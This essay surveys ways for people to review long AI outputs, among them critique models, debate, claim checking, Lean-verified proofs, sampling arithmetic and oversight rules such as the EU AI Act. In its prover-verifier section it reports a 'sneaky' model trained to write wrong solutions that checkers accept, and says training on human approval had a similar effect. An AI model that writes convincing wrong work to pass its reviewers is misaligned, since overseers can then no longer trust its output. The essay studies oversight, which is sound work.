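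The trial used passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Paid labellers listed as many faults as they could find in a short summary of each passage, with no time limit. The summaries came from a model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques from the same model and could copy any of them with a click.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
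|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws that labellers found | 27% | 45% |
| Model's summaries in which labellers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Valid faults listed per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The hidden flaws are the best test because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong. Labellers found two thirds more of these flaws with the critiques, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But they still missed more than half, although they could have read each passage in 6 to 12 minutes at 238 words per minute. Labellers also took slightly longer with the critiques because they had more faults to write down.

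Many of the extra faults were omissions, which readers often miss. The model could find them by comparing the summary with the original passage. It would have no such source to compare with the manager's report if none of the documents it could read mentioned delivery charges.

OpenAI later applied the same approach to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on short Python programs written by ChatGPT. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", which it enforced by checking whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT's comment was that a folder whose name began the same way would also pass.

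Contractors hid subtle bugs in such programs, choosing bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did.

Reading speed probably wasn't the limit, because the programs were short and the reviewers spent most of an hour on each. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

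The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the second person agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings in only 6 percent of cases.

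Not all of this difference comes from people reviewing better with a critique. The 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so they were probably worse than average. Some critiques may also have persuaded people to mark down a good answer. Even so, the result suggests a critic can help an organisation decide which approved work to check again.

### False warnings and errors that nobody flags

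Critics also report faults that aren't there. In the trial by Saunders and colleagues, the share of invalid faults hardly changed, but labellers listed more faults overall, so the number of invalid faults per misleading summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 (calculated from the table). If a writer has to answer every comment, the invalid ones take time and might lead the writer to change a correct passage.

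A critic that lists more possible problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of CriticGPT's list, but they didn't know which balance between the two would work best. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's but more than those by people working alone.

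A reviewer might also look only at what the critic flags. In the code trial, each reviewer started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. Reviewers often kept or deleted these comments but less often added their own.

The summary trial shows a similar pattern. Labellers with critiques listed about 50 percent more faults than unassisted labellers, but they copied most of them from the model. They copied about as many faults as unassisted labellers found in total, so they listed only about half as many of their own. This may be harmless if the model had already listed the faults they would have found.

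Neither trial shows how often people miss an unflagged error that they would otherwise have caught. Researchers could test this by planting two errors in a text and comparing how often people find the second when the first is flagged and when it isn't.

A reviewer who relies on a critic has to trust it about the passages it doesn't comment on. A lack of comments is weak evidence that a passage is correct, even when the critic is good at recognising poor work. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often tell a poor answer from a good one even when they couldn't write a critique identifying the fault. A critic could therefore give an overall score as well as comments, so that a low score with no comments would prompt the reviewer to look more closely.

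### How well models find errors in long reasoning

The summaries and programs in these trials were short. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,236 reasoning traces about mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens, which would take about 14 minutes to read at 238 wpm if they were all ordinary prose. The researchers divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, and graduates in the relevant subjects marked the faulty ones.

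GPT-4 Turbo did best of the models asked to list the faulty sections. On average it found 57 percent of the faulty sections, and 37 percent of its warnings were right. Models did better on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens than on those of 4,000 to 7,000. They were also generally better at spotting wrong calculations than wrong choices of method. A wrong choice of method may also be harder for a reviewer to notice.

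These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a reviewer can expect today. But most of the warnings from Chen and colleagues' 2026 error-tracing tool were still false.

All three reasoning models that He, Li and colleagues tested on their own traces were worse at finding errors in them than in other models' traces. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 percent lower on its own traces. This is a reason to use a different model as the critic, although it may still miss some of the same errors as the model that wrote the text.

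A tool can also rank sections by how suspicious they look, without deciding which are wrong. He, Li and colleagues tried this with process reward models, which score each step of a reasoning trace. The lowest-scoring section contained an error in 49 percent of traces for the best model and 9 percent for the weakest.

They then looked at the five lowest-scoring sections, slightly less than a third of an average trace. Five sections can include at most five faulty ones, and the best model captured 83 percent of the errors possible within that limit. The weakest model still captured 65 percent, so much of the success must come from traces with few sections or many errors, where almost any choice of five would do well.

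A reviewer who reads only the top-ranked sections also needs to understand them out of context. To judge whether a conclusion follows, she may have to look up a definition or assumption in a section that the tool rated safe.

### Debate

In a debate, two people or AI models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Researchers hope that exposing a false argument will be easier than defending one. If so, the judge can rely on each debater to point out the other's errors instead of searching the whole text herself.

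Early experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had limited time and had not read the whole passage did no better with the arguments than without them. Short extracts that people had chosen from the passage did help.

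The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in a second study the same year. Judges again scored about the same with or without the debate.

Later results were much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI models debate questions from QuALITY, the reading test whose questions are designed to be hard to answer by skimming. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. McAleese and colleagues note that judges also tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

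The difference in what the judges could read may explain much of the conflict. Khan and colleagues' judges could not see the passage, so the debate was their only source of evidence, and even one relevant quotation could help them a great deal. Judges who can consult the passage already have some of that evidence. The 60 percent score measures how well people did with almost no evidence, not how well they would have done by skimming the passage for the same length of time.

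Quotations may also have helped. Khan and colleagues' software marked each of the debaters' quotations that appeared word for word in the passage, so judges could trust its wording even when the debater was arguing for the wrong answer. This fits the earlier finding that extracts helped people when arguments alone did not.

Parrish and colleagues used written arguments with at most one round of replies, while Khan and colleagues' models argued over several rounds. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate and let judges question them. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

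No single experiment has varied all of these features, so their relative importance is uncertain. But a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, supports the first explanation. The judges, which were AI models, did better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had a text that the judges could not see, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

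The manager is somewhere between these cases. She has the report but not enough time to read it all, and she may not have the delivery records. Two models could argue about whether the present supplier delivered late, using quotations that software has checked against the records. She would still have to trust that the records are right and that at least one model has found the evidence that matters, because the debate will leave out the delivery charges if both models overlook them.

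McAleese and colleagues describe the early debate experiments as a "toy setting" because most used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories. To check a report by debate, someone first has to decide which of its many claims to debate.

### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write text that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with primary-school maths problems, after finding that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder for people to follow.

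Their method trains a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. It earns a reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions and repeat the process. A small verifier can't evaluate obscure reasoning, so the helpful prover has to write clearly to earn its reward.

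People with limited time then checked the solutions. As the helpful prover's training went on, they judged its solutions more accurately, even though it had trained against a small model and not against people. The prover's solutions became clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a model that the researchers trained only for correct answers.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because the same process that produced clear, correct solutions also produced more convincing wrong ones. A reviewer reading a single well-written solution can't tell from its style which role the model was in, so she has to trust that the developer trained and released the helpful version. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this concern is realistic, because ordinary training on human approval had a similar effect.

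The problems were also short, and each had a single right answer that a computer could use as a reward. A report on suppliers has no such answer, and it's uncertain whether the method would make the report's recommendation easier to check.

### Checking one claim at a time

Many tools divide a text into separate claims and place a source beside each, which makes every check smaller. The manager can compare one sentence about late deliveries with a line in the records without having to remember 12,000 words.

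A checking model can then sort the claims. In the Deep Research reports that Ye and colleagues examined, the checker marked about 48 of the 57 statements as correct. If the manager spent half an hour checking only the other nine or so, she would have about three minutes for each, instead of 31 seconds if she checked all 57.

She would be relying on the checker for the 48 statements it marked right. If it were wrong about just 5 percent of them, two or three false statements would remain in the report, about as many as it had marked wrong. Someone could estimate this error rate for a particular tool by checking a sample of the statements it marked right.

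Dividing a text into separate claims also hides some kinds of error. The savings of 12 percent on page 3 and 21 percent on page 30 might each have a source, perhaps from different years, so a reviewer would notice the conflict only by comparing the two claims. Checking claims one at a time can also miss a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, even if they are all true. The missing delivery charges aren't on the list because the report makes no claim about them.

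### Slowing people down

Most tools aim to save time, but some add a step to make people think. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Want Better GenAI Results?*, the researcher Renée Richardson Gosline calls these steps "speed bumps". She argues that people overestimate how well they can find flaws in AI text and tend to fixate on the AI's answer, even when they know it may be wrong. In research with the consulting firm Accenture, she found that the right kind of speed bump made people's work with AI more accurate overall.

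A hard-to-read font seems to have made people more suspicious of every question, including one with nothing wrong in it. A more specific step, such as asking a direct question, might work better because it can prompt people to use facts they overlook when judging whether a text is consistent.

An approval form could use this by asking the manager to enter the saving given on page 3 and the saving given in the conclusion before she signs. She would probably notice that 12 and 21 don't match. But someone would have to choose the right figures in advance, and reviewers who fill in the same form every day may start doing so without thinking.

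Friction also gives her no new evidence, and she might feel more confident in the report just because she has spent longer on it.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a computer can take over most of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write a theorem and its proof. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes the language's design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how long it is.

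OpenAI's release of mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows why tools for checking long texts are useful. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an internal model produced them, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result on average. No group of mathematicians could read this much new work as fast as such a model can write it.

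OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction that the error invalidated. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but it can invalidate every result that depends on it, including results in other papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 14 more papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

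About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A complete Lean proof would have ruled out this kind of error, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

The reader then mainly has to check that the Lean code states the right theorem, which can save a great deal of reading. OpenAI had earlier released ten results with Lean proofs and a file listing the main statements and their assumptions. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, someone checking the translation into Lean had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

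Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena gives an example that takes two lines of Lean, not counting the line that loads the library. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code is valid Lean, but the statement is false because it lets a, b and c be any of Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

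Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would be discovered when someone tried. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. A reviewer who saw only that the proof had passed might think someone had proved Fermat's theorem.

A theorem's statement can also depend on a lot of other code. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, whose statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. To understand what that theorem says, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions.

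One person would need 28 hours to read those definitions at 200 lines an hour, the careful rate for reviewing ordinary code. The mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. His reasoning holds for many mistakes, because a list with a wrongly defined group would probably be missing a real one, which would make the theorem false. But the theorem could still be provable if a definition were too broad.

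Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but someone who read only "comes with Lean code" could assume that it did.

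This helps explain why Leech and colleagues could report that 42 percent of the results had complete Lean certificates but also note that nobody had confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena still described the necessary tests as unfinished for many of the papers, though its author had no reason to expect them to fail.

A reviewer also has to know that the computer ran the check. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the same mathematician to look at 13 million lines of code. His own computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen the code compile. He saw it compile after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers of such a proof will have to rely on someone else to compile it.

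Lean also lets people mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and fill it in later, or add an assumption without proving it. Hatfield (2026) ran an AI model on 297 open problems and described on a Lean forum how his software rejected proofs containing any of 19 banned terms and checked which assumptions each proof used. Another member replied that the recommended way to verify AI-written proofs was a separate tool called Comparator. The kernel can also have faults, and Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which could let it accept a proof of something false.

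These are much smaller things to take on trust than hundreds of pages of argument, and other people can repeat the checks. But the method works only for claims that someone can state exactly. A computer could confirm that a saving of 12 percent follows from the suppliers' quotes, and the manager would then need to check only that it used the right quotes and the right formula. Someone would still have to check the delivery records to see whether the present supplier delivered late in four of the last twelve months.

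## Calculating a review plan from these limits

A computer can check a proof but not whether the current supplier delivered late, so the manager still has to decide how to spend half an hour reviewing a 12,000-word report. Her detection rates for a report this long are unknown, but simple arithmetic can still show what her choice depends on.

### Coverage times detection

Suppose the report contains one error, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. The manager catches it only if she reads that part of the report and notices that something is wrong:

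chance of catching the error = coverage × detection rate

If a reviewer reads 60 percent of the report and notices half of the errors in what she reads, her chance of catching any given error is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent.

She could skim the whole report or read part of it closely. Call the part she could read closely in the same time r, as a fraction of the whole. Skimming covers everything, so her chance of catching the error is simply her detection rate when skimming. With close reading, it is r times her detection rate when reading closely. Skimming is therefore better only if:

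detection rate when skimming > r × detection rate when reading closely

In half an hour, the manager can get through all 12,000 words at 400 wpm, or read a randomly chosen half at 200 wpm, so r is 0.5. Assume she notices 20 percent of errors at 400 wpm and 60 percent at 200 wpm. These rates are made up for the example.

Whole report at 400 wpm: 1 × 0.2 = 20%

Random half at 200 wpm: 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

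On these assumptions, she is more likely to catch the error if she reads half the report and leaves the other 6,000 words unread. The table shows the better option at other assumed rates. The figures in brackets are her chances of catching the error under each option, with the better option first.

| Detection rate at 400 wpm | 40% at 200 wpm | 60% at 200 wpm | 80% at 200 wpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Read half (20% or 10%) | Read half (30% or 10%) | Read half (40% or 10%) |
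| 20% | No difference (20%) | Read half (30% or 20%) | Read half (40% or 20%) |
| 30% | Skim (30% or 20%) | No difference (30%) | Read half (40% or 30%) |
| 50% | Skim (50% or 20%) | Skim (50% or 30%) | Skim (50% or 40%) |

The experiments don't show which row is realistic. The Dutch speakers who checked single questions caught two thirds of the errors when speed mattered and about four fifths when they aimed for accuracy. If the manager's two rates were that close, skimming would be much better, but her rate may fall much further when she hurries through a long report.

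The best choice also depends on the kind of error. The manager has to read both page 3 and page 30 to notice that the saving is 12 percent on one and 21 percent on the other. If she picks half the pages at random, she has about a one in four chance of including both. With the same assumed detection rates, her chance of catching the contradiction is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percent, compared with 20 percent if she skims. Both figures are probably too high, because people rarely notice contradictions between distant parts of a text. She would do better to search the document for every mention of the saving, which takes less than a minute.

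She might also do better than reading a random half by choosing what to read. Suppose she spends 10 minutes looking over the report and 20 minutes reading a third of it closely. If her choice is no better than random, she has only a 20 percent chance of catching the error. To match the 30 percent from reading a random half, she would have to choose a third that has a 50 percent chance of containing the error.

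She probably can't guess where an error is that well. Duggan and Payne's skimmers were only slightly selective, and they were looking for important information, not mistakes. But she can probably tell which errors would matter. A wrong date in the supplier's company history does no harm, while a wrong delivery record could lead her to drop a good supplier. It may therefore be worth checking the passages where an error would do the most harm, even if she has no idea where the errors are.

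### Checking a random sample of claims

The manager won't discover that the delivery figure is false by reading at any speed, so she may do better to spend her time looking up claims. If each check takes about three minutes, she can check ten claims in half an hour.

Suppose that 5 percent of the claims in a long output are wrong. A claim chosen at random then has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the chance that a sample of n claims includes at least one wrong one is:

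1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5 percent of the claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one error, so more often than not she would find none. The chance reaches 95 percent at 59 claims. The table gives the number of checks for other error rates.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of including a wrong one | Time at three minutes each |
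|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 42 min |
| 10% | 29 | 1 h 27 min |
| 5% | 59 | 2 h 57 min |
| 1% | 299 | 14 h 57 min |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the output. For a report with 200 claims, of which ten are wrong, 51 checks are enough. For an output with a million claims and the same error rate, 59 are enough. This makes sampling attractive for very long outputs, since the time needed to read everything grows with length.

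The calculation assumes that the manager recognises every wrong claim she checks. If she recognises only 60 percent of them, she needs 99 checks instead of 59. The sample also has to be random, because if she chooses the claims herself she may favour the ones that are easy to look up. She could number the claims and let a spreadsheet choose.

If all 59 claims are right, she has good evidence that fewer than about 5 percent of the claims in the whole output are wrong. In an output with 1,000 claims, dozens could still be wrong. For a supplier comparison, the more serious problem is that a single error can decide the outcome. If the report has 200 claims and only the delivery figure is false, a random sample of 59 has a 30 percent chance of including it. She would have to check 190 claims to raise that chance to 95 percent, but she would need only one check if she went straight to the delivery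 figure.

The same applies to agent transcripts. In the run of 98 actions that included a message to the wrong person, a random sample of ten actions would include that message about 10 percent of the time. A reviewer who looked only at the two actions that affected the outside world would be certain to see it.

Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how reliable a system is overall, but it is a poor way to decide whether to act on one report, and it can't reveal omissions.

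### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a colleague also reviews the report. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors they read, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error they have read is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so together they catch 84 percent of the errors that both read.

Their misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. If a quarter of the errors are impossible for either reviewer to spot, and each independently catches 80 percent of the rest, each still catches 60 percent overall (0.75 × 0.8), but together they catch only 72 percent. In the worst case they miss the same errors, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The table shows how this overlap affects three ways of dividing the work, with both people reading at 200 wpm.

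| Arrangement | Independent misses | Partly shared misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different halves, 30 minutes each | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Same half, 30 minutes each | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Whole report, one hour each | 84% | 72% | 60% |

With half an hour each, two reviewers should split the report, because reading a new page is worth more than reading one a colleague has already read. But neither will see both page 3 and page 30, so someone has to compare the main figures across the two halves.

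A second full reading takes another hour and helps most if the two readers would miss different things. If neither the manager nor her colleague has the delivery records, they will both miss the false figure, however carefully they read. She would gain more from someone in the warehouse who knows when the deliveries arrived, or from a colleague who, without having read the report, lists what it should cover.

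### A plan for half an hour

These calculations suggest a way for the manager to divide her half hour:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Skim the report to map it | 6 min |
| Choose the five claims that matter most and check them against sources | 15 min |
| Check two more claims, chosen at random | 6 min |
| Write down what she checked and what she did not read | 3 min |

Before opening the report, she should list what the decision depends on, such as price, delivery charges, reliability and the cost of leaving the present contract. She can then skim the headings, summary and conclusion to find where the report covers each one. If she finds nothing on delivery charges, the report may have left them out, which she might not have noticed by reading more closely. Six minutes is too short to skim all 12,000 words, but it should be enough to find the main sections.

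She can choose the five claims by asking of each one whether she would still change supplier if it were false. She probably would not if the claims about late deliveries or quoted prices were false, so she checks those against the delivery records and the quotes themselves, not an AI summary of them.

Two random checks will probably miss the errors in a single report. If 5 percent of its claims are wrong, the checks have about a 10 percent chance of including one of them. But if she approves ten reports a month from the same system, she will have checked 60 random claims after three months. That is enough to roughly estimate the system's error rate, if it hasn't changed much over that time and the reports are similar.

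The written record shows what her approval is based on. She might write that she checked five claims on which the recommendation depends and two others, and that she did not read sections 4 to 9. Her director can then decide whether that is enough for a contract of this size. With only a signature, the director might assume that she read everything.

The evidence for these steps varies. Researchers have tested skimming as a way to learn the main points of an article, but not whether the resulting overview helps people find errors. Controlled experiments support checking claims against sources instead of AI explanations. Random sampling has a mathematical justification, but choosing claims by consequence relies on the manager's ability to judge what matters. The time for each step is a guess that an organisation should adjust to its own reports.

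An organisation could test the whole plan on its own staff. In a guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests a "forced error" mode, in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people catch them. In one example, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose.

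AESIA recommends planting errors only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could cause real harm. People may be more careful in a test than in their ordinary work, so the measured detection rate is probably an upper estimate. A precise estimate also requires many planted errors. If reviewers find 12 of 20, their detection rate is 60 percent, give or take about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about ten points. Even the rough figure would be better than the rates assumed in the calculations above, and running the test at two reading speeds would show whether the staff should skim.

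### Daily limits on slides

American medical laboratories have for decades limited how fast cytology technicians examine slides of cells, such as cervical smears, for signs of cancer. The work resembles reviewing long AI outputs because most of what the technicians see is normal, there may be only a few abnormal cells, and nobody notices a missed one at the time.

Federal rules allow a technician to screen no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, including any at a second workplace. Over an eight-hour day, that allows 4.8 minutes per slide. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2021), set a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides, or six minutes each. A proposal from the Wadsworth Center (2026) appears to raise this to 100. The change suggests that there is no obvious point at which screening becomes unsafe, and that regulators have to choose a number.

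According to federal guidance, some people can't accurately examine the federal maximum of 100 slides, so each laboratory must set a limit for each technician and reassess it at least every six months. To judge a technician's accuracy, a supervisor reviews 10 percent of the cases the technician called negative. Laboratories must also record how many slides each person examined and how many hours it took.

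An organisation could copy much of this for AI reports by limiting how many a person approves in a day, having someone else recheck a tenth of the approvals, and lowering the limit for people who miss too much. The recheck is the most useful part because it provides information about missed errors that most workplaces lack. A fixed number would work less well for reports than for slides because reports vary more in length, and one may have 2,000 words while another has 20,000. A limit based on the number of claims or the hours of checking would be fairer.

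The limits also changed when machines began to help. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed 200 slides a day (2.4 minutes each) with the first image-assisted screening system, which it approved in 2003, and 170 (2.8 minutes each) with another about five years later. Under federal guidance, a device may have a higher limit if people review only a portion of each slide, but the limit is still 100 when they have to examine the whole slide. Regulators thus accepted less time per slide only if reviewers had less to examine, and relied on the device to select the right portion.

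A limit gives people enough time but doesn't ensure that they pay attention. Hallsworth, who suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises at once, also warns that if a system is nearly always right, its supervisor may become bored and stop looking properly. He suggests having people regularly do some of the work themselves to keep up their skills and interest.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

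The human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act (Article 14) applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain products and sensitive uses such as recruitment. The manager's supplier report would probably fall outside this category.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text in force since July 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

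Article 14 sets no limit on how much a person may review or how fast. One could argue that oversight is not "effective" when a reviewer has 30 minutes for a 50-minute report, but the text gives no figure to support this. Being aware of automation bias does not help much either, because a reviewer may know that she tends to trust AI reports and still have no time to check this one.

The article has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. At least two competent people must each verify an identification separately before an organisation acts on it. The separation matters because a second person who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it, and then the two people's misses are no longer independent. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two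 checks disproportionate.

None of these obligations applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

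Official guidance is also incomplete. In May 2026, the European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and said that guidelines on the requirements would follow. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, a system stays high-risk even if a human is involved. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by adding someone to approve the output.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) described the standards for checking compliance as still in development. DIN has since published a draft European standard on human oversight in Germany, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has sections on how quickly people must react, overload, testing for automation bias and keeping reviewers independent of each other. These are the right subjects for a rule about long outputs, but the text may still change.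 DIN gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

Other official advice puts more emphasis on time. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve the decisions. It calls on organisations to give reviewers enough time and lists auditing and sampling among its practical approaches.

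AESIA's guide says that people often can't intervene in every action a system takes because there are too many. For high-risk uses, it still generally recommends that a person validate each action, even when the volume is high, but it doesn't say how a person should keep up. The guide is not binding, and the law has not resolved this conflict.

### Should people check machine-speed output at all?

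The software researcher Martin Monperrus thinks people should not try to keep up with AI output. He argues that review works only when the writer and the reviewer work at similar speeds. A good programmer writes a few hundred careful lines a day, which a colleague can read. An AI model writes as much in seconds, and can draft 50 research papers in the hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one.

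He thinks the result is worse than a delay, because the reviewers become exhausted, take shortcuts and end up approving everything while the organisation still believes that someone is checking. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that AI should review what AI writes.

A reviewer's chance of catching a given error is the share of the output she reads multiplied by her detection rate. At 200 wpm for six hours a day, she can read 72,000 words, or six reports of 12,000 words. If the organisation produces six reports a day and her detection rate is 60 percent, she has a 60 percent chance of catching any one error. At 60 reports a day, her coverage falls to 10 percent and her chance to 6 percent. At 600, her coverage is 1 percent and her chance is 0.6 percent. Even if she caught every error in what she read, she would catch only one in a hundred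 overall. Better training, clearer layouts and faster reading can't make up for a hundredfold increase in output.

The software company that doubled its output offers some support for this. It moved partway towards the arrangement Monperrus recommends and saw no obvious damage, although some errors may not have been found yet.

Naito (2026) starts from a similar premise in *The Supervision Paradox* but reaches the opposite conclusion, that organisations should limit AI output to what people can really examine. He argues that people remain legally responsible for what AI systems do but can examine only so much, and that competition will push output beyond this limit. In his view, automated checkers don't solve the problem because someone has to verify them.

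Naito adds that reviewers may get worse with practice. As they get used to the regular style of AI text, it becomes their sense of what is normal, so a subtle error in familiar wording no longer feels wrong. If he is right, more output would lower the detection rate as well as coverage. He infers this from existing psychological theories and has not tested it by following reviewers over time. He also limits his argument to fields where errors have very serious consequences and nobody can verify the output formally or mechanically.

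That restriction suggests the best reply to Monperrus. Reviewers can often judge an AI's output by checking a much shorter text, whereas he assumes they have to read what the AI wrote. For a Lean proof, this text is mainly the statement of the theorem. For an agent transcript, it may be the few actions that changed something in the outside world. In these cases the output can grow much longer without adding much to the reviewer's work.

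Sampling also gets around the limit on reading, because the number of checks hardly grows with the length of the output. It answers part of Naito's objection to automated checkers too, since people can estimate how often a checker is wrong without repeating all of its work. They can examine a random sample of the claims it passed, and plant errors to see how many it catches. Monperrus's arrangement needs some check of this kind, because two AI systems that miss the same kinds of errors could agree on wrong results indefinitely.

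However, the reply works only if the decisive part stays small. If every supplier report has five claims that someone must check against records, and each check takes three minutes, one person can handle 24 reports in a six-hour day. This is four times as many as she could read closely, but far fewer than 600. Checking the decisive claims in all 600 reports would take 150 hours a day, or 25 people. An organisation that can't spare that many people has to let software check some of the decisive claims, as Monperrus proposes, or produce fewer reports, as Naito does.
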